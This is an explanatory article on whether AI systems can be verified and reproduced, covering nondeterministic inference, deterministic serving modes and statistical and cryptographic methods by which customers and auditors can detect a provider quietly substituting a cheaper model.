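# Can AI systems be made verifiable and reproducible, and would people check them?

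## What does it mean to verify an AI system?

Verifying an AI system means establishing that a claim about the system, or about something it produced, is true, using a procedure that does not rely on the provider's word alone. Reproducibility is narrower. It means that running the same model again on the same input with the same settings gives the same result. Engineers call this bitwise reproducibility when every bit of the two results matches.

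*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) asked to what extent AI developers make claims about their systems that others can assess. It cautioned that such claims are only part of trustworthy development, since laws and their enforcement also matter. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) sets a stricter requirement that any party using an AI component in its own systems should be able to establish independently that the component is what its producer claims. Both formulations concern what people could check, which is separate from whether they do, and verification techniques protect people only when someone uses them.

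### How a hosted model produces a reply

Suppose that a patient at a clinic takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks for ibuprofen. The clinician types into a chat window to ask whether the two drugs interact. The correct answer is yes, because together they raise the risk of bleeding. The model that replies is hosted, meaning that a provider runs it on its own computers and the clinic reaches it over the internet. Such products are commercially available. *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, an OpenAI help page for the clinical version of its chatbot, lists clinical questions, discharge instructions and summaries of patient information among the product's uses.

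The provider's software cuts the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed calculation that combines them with the tokens of a text. Training sets the weights, which normally stay the same from one question to the next. The calculation gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) stresses that a separate sampling procedure, not the model itself, picks the next token from these probabilities. The software then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

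OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, includes a sample reply in which the model greets a user. The token "Hello" has a probability of about 73% and "Hi" about 27%, and either would do. Which token is drawn matters more for the clinic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first token of the reply has a 90% chance of being "Yes" and a 10% chance of being "No". If ten clinics send the identical question, on average one will receive a reply that begins with "No".

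A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability is proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the clinic's 90% for "Yes" becomes about 99%, and at T = 2 it falls to 75%. As T approaches zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical replies, because differences in hardware and software can slightly change the arithmetic.

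Customers do not always control these settings. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to developers in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature a customer sends, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. OpenAI used to offer a "seed", a number meant to make the random draws repeatable, but it never guaranteed identical results and has marked the feature for retirement.

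The clinician sees almost none of this. The weights stay on the provider's machines, as do any instructions the provider adds to the question. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's guide to such models. The customer pays for those tokens but cannot read them, though a summary is available for some models. A program that calls the model directly receives the model's name with the reply, but that name is just text filled in by the provider's server.

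### Five claims about one reply

"Is this reply verified?" has no single answer, because a clinic could want any of five different things established.

Reproducibility is the claim that another run would give the same reply. It matters most after something has gone wrong, when an investigator wants to replay the event. The investigator needs the same model, but providers often replace models. OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" always points to a recent version of the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed that version in August, October and November 2026. It has also scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to be shut down in December 2026. A clinic that saved its question and every setting still could not repeat the run once the provider had withdrawn the model.

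Execution integrity is the claim that the promised model computed this reply, from the clinic's actual question and with the promised settings. The claim is false in cases of model substitution, where the provider serves a smaller or compressed model, which costs less to run, under the name of the one the clinic paid for. Execution integrity does not guarantee a correct answer, but it makes earlier test results relevant to the reply. Suppose the promised model got 98 of 100 test questions about drug interactions right. That score is evidence about today's reply only if the same model produced it.

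Part of this would be easy if the clinic had downloaded the model. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint. The clinic could hash its copy and compare the result with the hash the developer published. A match shows that the clinic has the right file but, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out, not how the developer produced it. The clinic can't do this check on a hosted model because it has no file to hash.

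A third kind of claim is that a model meets a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, on all inputs. For example, the clinic might keep a list of dangerous drug pairs and require a warning in every reply about a listed pair. Claiming that the model always follows this rule is much stronger than claiming that it passed a test, because no test can cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of just twenty tokens. The specification itself may also be incomplete. If someone forgot to list warfarin and ibuprofen as a pair, the model could follow the rule perfectly and still give this patient's clinician bad advice.

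Verifying an AI system can also mean checking whether its explanations are faithful, which means that they report what produced the output. If a model replies "No, because the two drugs belong to different classes," that reason may be plausible yet have played no part in its answer. Faithfulness is different from reproducibility, though the two are easy to confuse because both seem to show how the system reached its output. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) separates them with two cases from banking. A bank may have a faithful explanation of why it refused a mortgage but lack the old records needed to reconstruct the decision. Or it may replay a money-laundering check perfectly without learning why the system escalated the case.

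The last thing to verify is whether the answer is true, which here means whether the two drugs interact. A checker may test a slightly different statement from the one that matters. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which deals with research results that AI helped to produce, calls a piece of evidence "statement-faithful" only if it establishes the claim with the same objects, conditions and quantitative detail. A successful run of a checking tool does not show that the tool checked what the author meant. In the clinic, even a sound article about ibuprofen gel on healthy skin would be a poor check on a question about tablets. The paper also rejects agreement between AI systems as evidence that the right statement was checked. If a clinician asks a second chatbot and gets the same "No", both chatbots may have misread the question in the same way.

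Each of the five claims can hold when the other four fail.

| Claim | A case where only this claim holds | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A cheap substitute model answers "No" on every run. It invents its reason and omits warnings for listed pairs. | Anyone able to run the same model again: the provider, or outsiders if the weights are public |
| Execution integrity | The promised model ran as agreed, but chance produced a "No" that the next run would not repeat. The reason is invented, and the model omits warnings for some listed pairs. | The clinic or an auditor, given evidence from the provider; with less certainty, a customer who compares many replies |
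| Meeting the specification | A substitute model warns about every listed pair, but this pair is not on the list. It answers "No" on one run and "Yes" on the next, with invented reasons. | A specialist with the weights and a precise rule; testers without the weights can find violations but cannot rule them out |
| Faithful explanation | A substitute model answers "No" because it compared drug classes, and reports exactly that. Another run gives another answer, and some listed pairs get no warning. | Researchers who can examine or alter the model's internal calculations |
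| Truth | A substitute model happens to draw "Yes" this time. Its reason is invented, and it omits warnings for listed pairs. | A pharmacist, or anyone with a reliable reference work |

Truth is the only property a person can check without access to the model. For the rest, much of the evidence lies with the provider, which has an interest in the outcome. In computer science terms, a prover produces evidence that a claim holds, and a verifier checks that evidence without trusting the prover. A sound procedure lets an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim and gives a dishonest prover almost no chance of passing off a false one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies these roles to rules between states. The prover declares which code, data and intermediate weights went into training a model, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen parts of the work to test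 the declaration.

An auditor can verify the system instead of the clinic. An audit is an examination of a system, against stated questions or standards, by someone other than its developer or operator. The auditor may get access that no customer has. Different audiences may need different evidence. In the banking example, a record that satisfies a government examiner may be useless to the applicant who was denied the mortgage.

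### From an available check to a protected patient

Between the existence of a check and any benefit to the patient lie four steps.

1. The check is available. Some procedure exists that would reveal this particular error, and the clinician can reach it. OpenAI's clinical product attaches citations to its answers so that users can verify the evidence, but some of the cited articles sit behind a subscription. A proof of execution integrity would not count here at all, because it cannot reveal that a correctly computed answer is false.
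2. Someone uses it. The clinician opens the article and reads the relevant part. A row of citations under a reply has no effect on a reader who never clicks.
3. The user understands the result. The clinician has to see that the article contradicts the reply, and that it concerns tablets and a patient on warfarin.
4. The user acts on it. The clinician prescribes a different painkiller. A busy person may notice a conflict and go ahead anyway, and so may one who has no alternative to hand.

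Because each step works only on the cases that got through the one before, the shares multiply:

protected share = available × used × understood × acted on

In an example with invented figures, a suitable check is available for 90% of 1,000 wrong replies (900). Clinicians use the check in 20% of those cases (180), understand the result in 80% of the cases they check (144), and act on it in 75% of the cases they understand (108). The checks stop fewer than 11% of the errors, even though every rate except use is at least 75%. If clinicians checked twice as often and nothing else changed, the checks would stop 216 errors.

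The shares have to describe *wrong* replies. A clinician who checks one reply in five may pick the ones that seem odd, and so catch more errors than someone who picks at random. But if the wrong replies are the fluent and confident ones, the same clinician would catch fewer. Knowing how often people check is therefore not enough to work out how many errors they find.

The multiplication also leaves out deterrence. If a provider knows that any customer might detect a substituted model, it has a reason to serve the promised one, even if almost no customers check. So a rarely used check on execution integrity may protect many customers who never run it. Deterrence does much less to make answers true, because the provider did not choose to have the model give a wrong answer about warfarin, and the threat of a check does not correct that answer.

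### What "fully verifiable" would require

Under this division, a system is fully verifiable if someone other than the provider can check each of the five claims for every reply, using an affordable procedure that confirms true claims and exposes false ones. Parts of this standard are out of reach for reasons that have little to do with computing. If no one has studied two drugs together, no procedure at the clinic's desk can settle whether they interact. A rule such as "never give harmful advice" is too vague for anyone to prove that a model obeys it. So calling a system "verifiable" makes sense only with a list of the claims that can be checked. A provider that calls its service verifiable because it proves which model it ran has covered only one of the five.

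Even the full standard would complete only the first of the four steps. In the invented example, it would raise availability from 90% to 100%, which would increase the number of wrong replies the clinic stops from 108 in 1,000 to 120.

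## Can the same model be made to give the same answer twice?

On most servers, the clinic's question can get different replies each time it is asked, even with greedy decoding, which should produce the same reply every time. The replies vary because of how computers round numbers, combined with how busy the server is. Engineers can remove this variation if they accept some loss of speed.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

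Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. When a computer adds a tiny number to a huge one, the tiny number can vanish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with two sums, where 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros:

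(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Both sums equal 0.1 on paper, but in floating-point arithmetic the result depends on the order of addition. In the upper sum, the computer adds 0.1 to the huge number but has no digits left to store it, so subtracting the huge number leaves 0. In the lower sum, the huge numbers cancel first, which leaves 0.1.

For every token it writes, a language model adds up long lists of numbers on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work in parallel. The order of addition changes with the number of other customers using the model at the same time. Engineers commonly blamed a race between the cores, in which whichever core finished first added its part first, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this explanation does not fit. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time, and the programs that models normally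 use to write text do not let cores race.

A server processes requests in batches, which are larger when the server is busy. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a kernel that has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, there is enough work for both cores without splitting, and one core adds the numbers in sequence. Suppose the machine keeps three significant digits and the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to exactly 1,012. The lone request gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. In the batch of four, each 4 is lost to rounding as the core adds it, so the total is 1,000.

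Real formats keep more accurate totals than this, and the discrepancy usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the leading token is much more probable than the others. In the clinic's example, "Yes" was nine times as probable as "No", and rounding will almost never reverse that. But some choices are much closer. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, examined 2.6 million token choices by three small models. In about 1% of them, the leading token was less than about 11% more probable than the runner-up (for example, 52% against 48%). At that rate, a thousand-token reply contains around ten near ties.

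A single changed token can change the rest of a reply, because the model reads its own text before it chooses the next token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six new requests a second, with 512 tokens per reply. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and a few matched to the end. After the first difference, most matched for almost no tokens before they differed again.

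### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model with public weights, at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

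The company then ran the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were identical.

It measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one kernel was improved. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports this as a throughput penalty of about 61.5%, but that is the increase in time from 26 to 42 seconds. Throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, fell by about 38%.

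Queens is part of New York City, so that difference misled nobody, but other differences change the answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, again with greedy decoding. Load alone changed the text of the reply on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, and the final answer on 33 and 16 respectively. The model with 33 changed answers still got between 93.7% and 94.0% right at every load. A benchmark score can therefore stay stable even when individual answers change with server load.

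### What serving software offers in 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have a deterministic mode that an operator can switch on with one setting. SGLang's mode also accepts a seed for each request, so a reply sampled at random at a higher temperature can be reproduced. In late November 2026, vLLM's documentation page for its mode, *Batch Invariance*, still described the feature as "in beta".

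The slowdown from deterministic inference depends heavily on the size of the system. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, and recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging. Xin and colleagues got a similar result for a model of that size, but for larger models spread over four GPUs, the time per token rose to 1.6 to 6.3 times normal in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times normal in vLLM. The most extreme figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

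The slowdown can also affect customers who never asked for repeatability. In a test by Gond and colleagues, only one request in a batch of eleven needed a deterministic reply, but SGLang had to process the whole batch in the slower mode. It produced 415 tokens a second instead of a possible 931.

Several groups have tried to reduce the slowdown. LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates text at full speed, then recalculates recent tokens in a fixed order and replaces any that differ. It does this only for requests that need it. CoRun keeps the batch at a constant size by filling empty places with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's deterministic mode, though it works badly when few requests are running. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the problem comes from switching between them, so Detent fixes the choice of kernel in advance.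 Xin and colleagues report that its time per token is only 4% to 17% above normal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the overhead of the model's batch-invariant text generation as negligible. These figures come from each system's own developers, but they all suggest that a large slowdown is avoidable.

A "deterministic" mode may not be deterministic for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts a mode as deterministic only if two requests with the same prompt and the same random state get bitwise identical scores for every possible token, however the server processed them. Its tests varied the batch size, split long prompts, reused stored work from earlier requests, and compared writing a text with reading it in one go. vLLM's mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B the vLLM and SGLang modes both failed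 some comparisons in every category. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so an operator has to check that the exact model is covered. Qin and colleagues also built an engine, backed by machine-checked proofs, that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but runs more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Fixing the order of addition does not help if other customers' text affects the calculation itself. This can happen in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that when those sub-networks have limited capacity, which ones process a token may depend on the other tokens in the batch.

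### Different hardware

All these methods assume the type of chip stays the same. Cooper and colleagues ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, with identical software and greedy decoding. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems. The software picks different kernels for different chips, and the circuits that multiply matrices round numbers in undocumented ways that vary between chip generations.

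More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and proposed storing most weights in 16 bits but doing the calculations in 32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, this cut the share of problems with diverging outputs to at most 0.5%. But extra precision alone can't guarantee zero flips, because the number of near ties shrinks only in proportion to the gap. Ten times less noise gives a tenth as many flips, with no threshold below which they stop.

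The alternative is to make every chip perform the same additions in the same order, using only basic instructions whose rounding an engineering standard defines. Cooper and colleagues did this for the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation. Outputs no longer diverged in eleven of twelve combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the output for one problem still differed because of a kernel they had not fixed, but the final answer was the same on all three chips. They have not shown that the method works across manufacturers.

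One cause of divergence in their experiments had nothing to do with arithmetic. The template that wraps a user's question for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a set of runs crossed midnight, the model received different prompts, and the apparent divergence between chips rose by up to 37.6% where there would otherwise have been none. To replay a reply, an operator therefore has to save the exact tokens the model received, not just the text the user typed.

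### Training runs

Repeating a training run is much harder than repeating a reply. Training repeats a cycle a great many times. In each cycle, the model processes a batch of text, a "backward pass" calculates how each weight should change, and the software updates the weights. A rounding difference in one update carries over into every later one. The software also makes random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training data, but it can repeat these from a saved seed.

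*DeepSeek-V4* describes how ordinary kernels for the backward pass let many cores add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so the result can vary between runs. DeepSeek instead gave each group of cores its own storage and then combined the results in a fixed order. This helps its engineers trace the numerical cause of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's training error.

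LMSYS and the developers of a training program called slime demonstrated fully repeatable reinforcement learning on a modest scale. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and the software adjusts the weights to favour those that score well. Two runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. Making the runs match required deterministic text generation, an older attention kernel with a repeatable backward pass and a few settings that forbid nondeterministic operations.

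A training run on thousands of chips is harder to repeat exactly. The chips must combine their calculations at every update, so using a different number of them can change the order of addition. If a chip fails and the run resumes from a saved copy of the weights, the software also has to recover its exact place in the data and in every sequence of random numbers. DeepSeek-V4's training rounds some values up or down at random to reduce traffic between chips, so an exact replay needs those random numbers too. A full repeat takes as much computation as the original, so a checker would more realistically re-run short stretches between saved copies, as proposed in schemes for proving how a developer trained a model.

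Developers have their own reason to use deterministic kernels. In reinforcement learning, one program usually writes the answers and another recalculates their probabilities to update the model, and rounding differences between the two can ruin training. In a test by Xin and colleagues, the average score of an ordinary run fell from 0.73 to 0.44, while a run in which the two programs matched bit for bit reached 0.84. If deterministic kernels spread for this reason, outside checkers will get much of what they need without having to persuade developers to adopt them.

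### Retired models and agents

Once a provider retires a hosted model, only the provider can replay a reply, and only if it has kept the weights and matching serving software and still has suitable chips. A clinic that expects to replay replies years later would be safer with a model it can download or a contract that requires the provider to keep an archive.

An agent is a program in which a model works through a task by using tools, such as web search or a patient database, and reading what they return. Even if the model is repeatable, the agent can behave differently when a web page it reads has changed since the first run. If the clinic's agent read a drug reference at 10:03 and the publisher corrected the entry at noon, running the agent again that evening would not show why it gave its original advice.

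An investigator can keep tool results the same across runs by recording everything the tools returned and feeding it back to the model at the same points. The replay tests whether the same model, given the same information, takes the same steps. It also avoids repeating real actions such as ordering a drug. But the recording covers only the tool calls made in the original run. If the replayed model makes a different search, there is no stored result to give it, so a single different token can end the replay.

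Reproducing a single reply requires holding only a few things constant, though the other cases require more. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got bitwise identical results by fixing the chip model, the software versions, the compressed number format with its kernels, and the number of chips that share each calculation.

| What to replay | What to record | Who can record it |
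|---|---|---|
| A reply on the same kind of server | Exact input tokens, hash of the weights, temperature and seed, chip model, software and kernel versions, number format, chips per calculation. Batch sizes too, unless the kernels are batch-invariant | Whoever runs the server |
| A reply on different chips | The same items, with kernels that add in the same order on both chips | Whoever runs the server |
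| A training run | The data and their order, all seeds, the code, the arrangement of chips, every restart, saved copies of the weights | The developer |
| A reply from a hosted model | Question, settings, reply, time and model name. Also the added instructions, the weights and the serving software | The customer for the first group, only the provider for the second |
| An agent's run | Everything needed for each reply, plus each tool request and the full content returned, in order and with times | Whoever runs the agent, with the provider's help if the model is hosted |

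For a clinic, such a log would hold patients' details, and so it becomes something to protect as well as something to keep.

### What repeatability is good for

Reproducible answers help engineers most immediately. If a failure happens on every run, they can change one thing at a time until it stops. And when a routine test gives a new result after a software update, they know the update caused it.

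Repeatability can also help settle a dispute. Suppose the clinic says the model answered "No" about warfarin and ibuprofen, and the provider denies it. An independent expert with the weights and a complete log could run the question again. If the result is "No", the clinic's account fits the log. If it is "Yes", either the log is wrong or a different computation produced the reply, and the replay alone can't show which. The replay relies on an accurate log, so a party that can edit the log can change the result.

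Checking someone else's computation also becomes simpler. *DiFR* points out that with deterministic kernels on fixed hardware, a verifier can run the model once and test for exact equality. Real services mix chips and software, so other checks tolerate some numerical noise. The verifier may not have to generate the reply again, because a model can process a finished text in one pass, which is ten to a hundred times more efficient than writing it token by token, according to Gond and colleagues. This faster check can be exact only if processing the text in one pass produces the same bits as generating it. In tests by Qin and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang's deterministic mode with one of its attention kernels produced the same bits in only 3 of 384 comparisons.

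A reproducible answer can still be false. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition while producing output that differs from what the model should have calculated. If "No" is the model's most probable reply about warfarin and ibuprofen, greedy decoding on a deterministic server will give every clinic the same dangerous advice. A fixed seed can also hide variation in the model's answers. In the earlier example, the model had a 10% chance of starting with "No", and a seed that produces "No" once will produce it in every replay. Running the model with ten different seeds would give the clinician a better chance of noticing the variation.

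## Can a customer tell which model produced an answer?

A customer who collects enough replies can often tell whether a provider is running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) as promised. If the model is closed and bought directly from its developer, a customer acting alone can learn little more than whether the service has changed.

### Why the model might not be the promised one

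A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 at 4 bits. Storing the weights less precisely, called quantization, lets a provider use fewer chips but may make the model slightly worse. Serving an 8-billion-weight model from the same family instead saves even more memory.

The temptation to replace the model is greater when a middleman sells the access. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes gateways that offer many developers' models through one address. A gateway can replace the model for some or all requests, through a misconfiguration, to cut costs or to deceive. Developers also make mistakes. *DiFR* describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the model's most likely tokens from being chosen, and put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

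A customer can seldom tell from one reply which model produced it or whether that model was set up correctly. A large model and a smaller version of it will probably both say that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, and the promised model will word the answer differently from one run to the next. In the *DiFR* experiments, models with minor set-up faults often produced more than 95% of the tokens that the correct set-up would have produced, so the evidence has to come from many tokens.

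### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a two-sample problem in statistics. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

Their best test counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token. It then combines three averages:

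difference = (average match between two reference replies) + (average match between two service replies) − 2 × (average match between one of each)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two service replies match at 14, and a reference reply and a service reply match at 9. The difference is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the same model wrote both sets, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. To check whether a difference of 8 could be chance, the customer can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test counts the models as different. With this threshold, the test wrongly flags an identical model about 5% of the time.

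Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts, ten replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply. The median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% for quantized models and for models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always distinguished models from different families, but it told Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time. A smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute, and this result suggests it is one of the harder ones to detect.

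Partial substitution is even harder to detect because the difference in the formula is a squared distance. If a provider sends only one request in ten to the substitute, the expected difference shrinks a hundredfold, from 8 to 0.08. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services.

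Both tests need a trustworthy reference. For an open-weight model, the customer can download the weights or rent a machine to run them. Only the developer has the weights of a closed model, but the customer can still compare this month's replies with last month's to detect changes in the service. A change may be an announced update, though, and the comparison would not detect a cheaper model that the developer had served from the first day.

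A customer of a reseller is better off, because they can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its answers are stable but differ from those of cheaper models. In tests on 16 services, the method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. The customer still has to trust the developer's own service.

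### Re-running with the same random numbers

If the customer has the weights and knows the random seed, an honest provider's output can vary much less. *DiFR* uses this in a method called Token-DiFR, which relies on a common way of sampling. The model gives every token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, and the temperature scales them.

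1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, the settings and the seed, and the provider returns a reply.
2. The verifier feeds the question and the finished reply through its own copy of the model in one pass, which gives the scores at every position.
3. The verifier recreates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the scores and finds the token that should have won.
4. At each position, it subtracts the total of the provider's token from the winning total. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero.
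5. It caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs on different hardware.

In the clinic's example, scores of 2.2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" correspond to the 90% and 10% probabilities. Suppose the seed adds 0.3 to "Yes" and 1.1 to "No", for totals of 2.5 and 1.1. If the provider's reply begins with "No", the gap is 1.4, far more than rounding would normally explain. If the totals had been 1.71 for "Yes" and 1.70 for "No", an honest server might have chosen "No" because of rounding, and the gap of 0.01 would barely affect the average.

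When both sides ran the promised model, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model compressed to 4 bits, Token-DiFR reached an AUC of 0.9993 with 300 tokens. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of text from the compressed model scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest batch. It doesn't show how well the method works when false alarms must be rare. Over thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, the AUC was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000.

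Smaller changes took much more text to detect. Reliably detecting compression of only the model's stored working data for earlier tokens took 3,000 to 10,000 tokens under the 1% limit. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 went undetected even with 10,000 tokens when the honest runs came from mixed hardware. However, *DiFR* reports that other ways of combining the gaps detect such small deviations better.

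The seed also makes cheating harder. Without one, a verifier can measure how improbable the reply's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. In one experiment, adjusting a compressed model's temperature until this average looked normal made this method almost no better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model.

To let customers check ordinary answers, which are sampled at temperatures above zero, the provider has to accept a seed and disclose how it samples. Anyone with the model's weights can already spot-check answers generated at temperature zero, because these don't need a seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the promised model only to customers who ask for temperature zero.

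### Records from inside the model

Providers can supply evidence beyond the text of an answer. As a model processes a token, each layer produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs small values most. Each record takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the last-layer activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B.

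A verifier with the weights runs the finished text through the model and compares the activations with the record. It rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Across honest runs with different chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as to always praise tacos, at least 67 differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did. The method made no errors in these tests, but the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model was small.

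*DiFR* includes a similar method that compresses the activations with a random projection. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Activation records show that the promised model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could write the reply with a small model and then run it through the large one to produce a valid record. Processing a finished text takes much less computation than generating it, so the provider could save a lot, although it would still need enough memory for the large model. Combining the records with Token-DiFR makes this much harder, because the small model's words would also have to match those the large model would generate with the agreed seed.

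*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of TOPLOC. Its developers built a reasoning model using text generated on computers they had no reason to trust, so they checked the records with TOPLOC, rewarding valid work and penalising invalid work. A verifier can check a random selection instead of everything, because the machines do not know in advance which pieces it will pick.

### Checking a model whose weights are secret

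All these re-runs require the model's weights, which developers of closed models do not share. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without its cooperation.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a provider to cooperate with an audit while keeping its weights secret. The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision model. While generating each reply, it logs the model's token scores and sends the user a hash of the log, so that it cannot alter the log later. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after receiving a reply. The provider must then prove how much the logged scores differ from those the full-precision model would give for the same text.

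Guo and colleagues call the spread of these distances across tokens the logit distance distribution (a "logit" is a token's score). One way to measure the distance is to add up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and halve the total. If one version gives "Yes" 90% and "No" 10%, and the other gives 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. When Llama 3 70B was run honestly at 16 bits, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens. That share rose to 1.7% when the model was run at 8 bits, and to 11% when Llama 3 8B was used instead.

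Auditing a single request detected 8-bit compression only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model and questions, but detected a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time. An auditor looking for compression therefore has to sample many requests. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 honest requests would trigger a false alarm, but they tested only a few thousand requests and extrapolated from them using a statistical model of rare events.

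Logging slowed the service by 1% or less, but producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the reply. That was even though the prototype ran its proofs in a protected area of an Intel processor instead of using full cryptographic proofs, which are slower still. The published hash ties every reply to one set of weights, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether those are the weights of the advertised model.

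### Missed substitutions and false accusations

Each of these tests needs a threshold, and setting it to catch more substitutions also means wrongly flagging more honest services. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 services, 50 of which have substituted a model, using a test that detects 77.4% of substitutions and wrongly flags 5% of honest services. The test would flag about 39 of the 50 services that substituted a model and about 48 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged services would be honest.

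The auditor could flag a service only if it fails two tests. If the errors are independent, this cuts the number of honest services flagged by 46, to about two, but it also cuts the number of cheats caught from 39 to 30.

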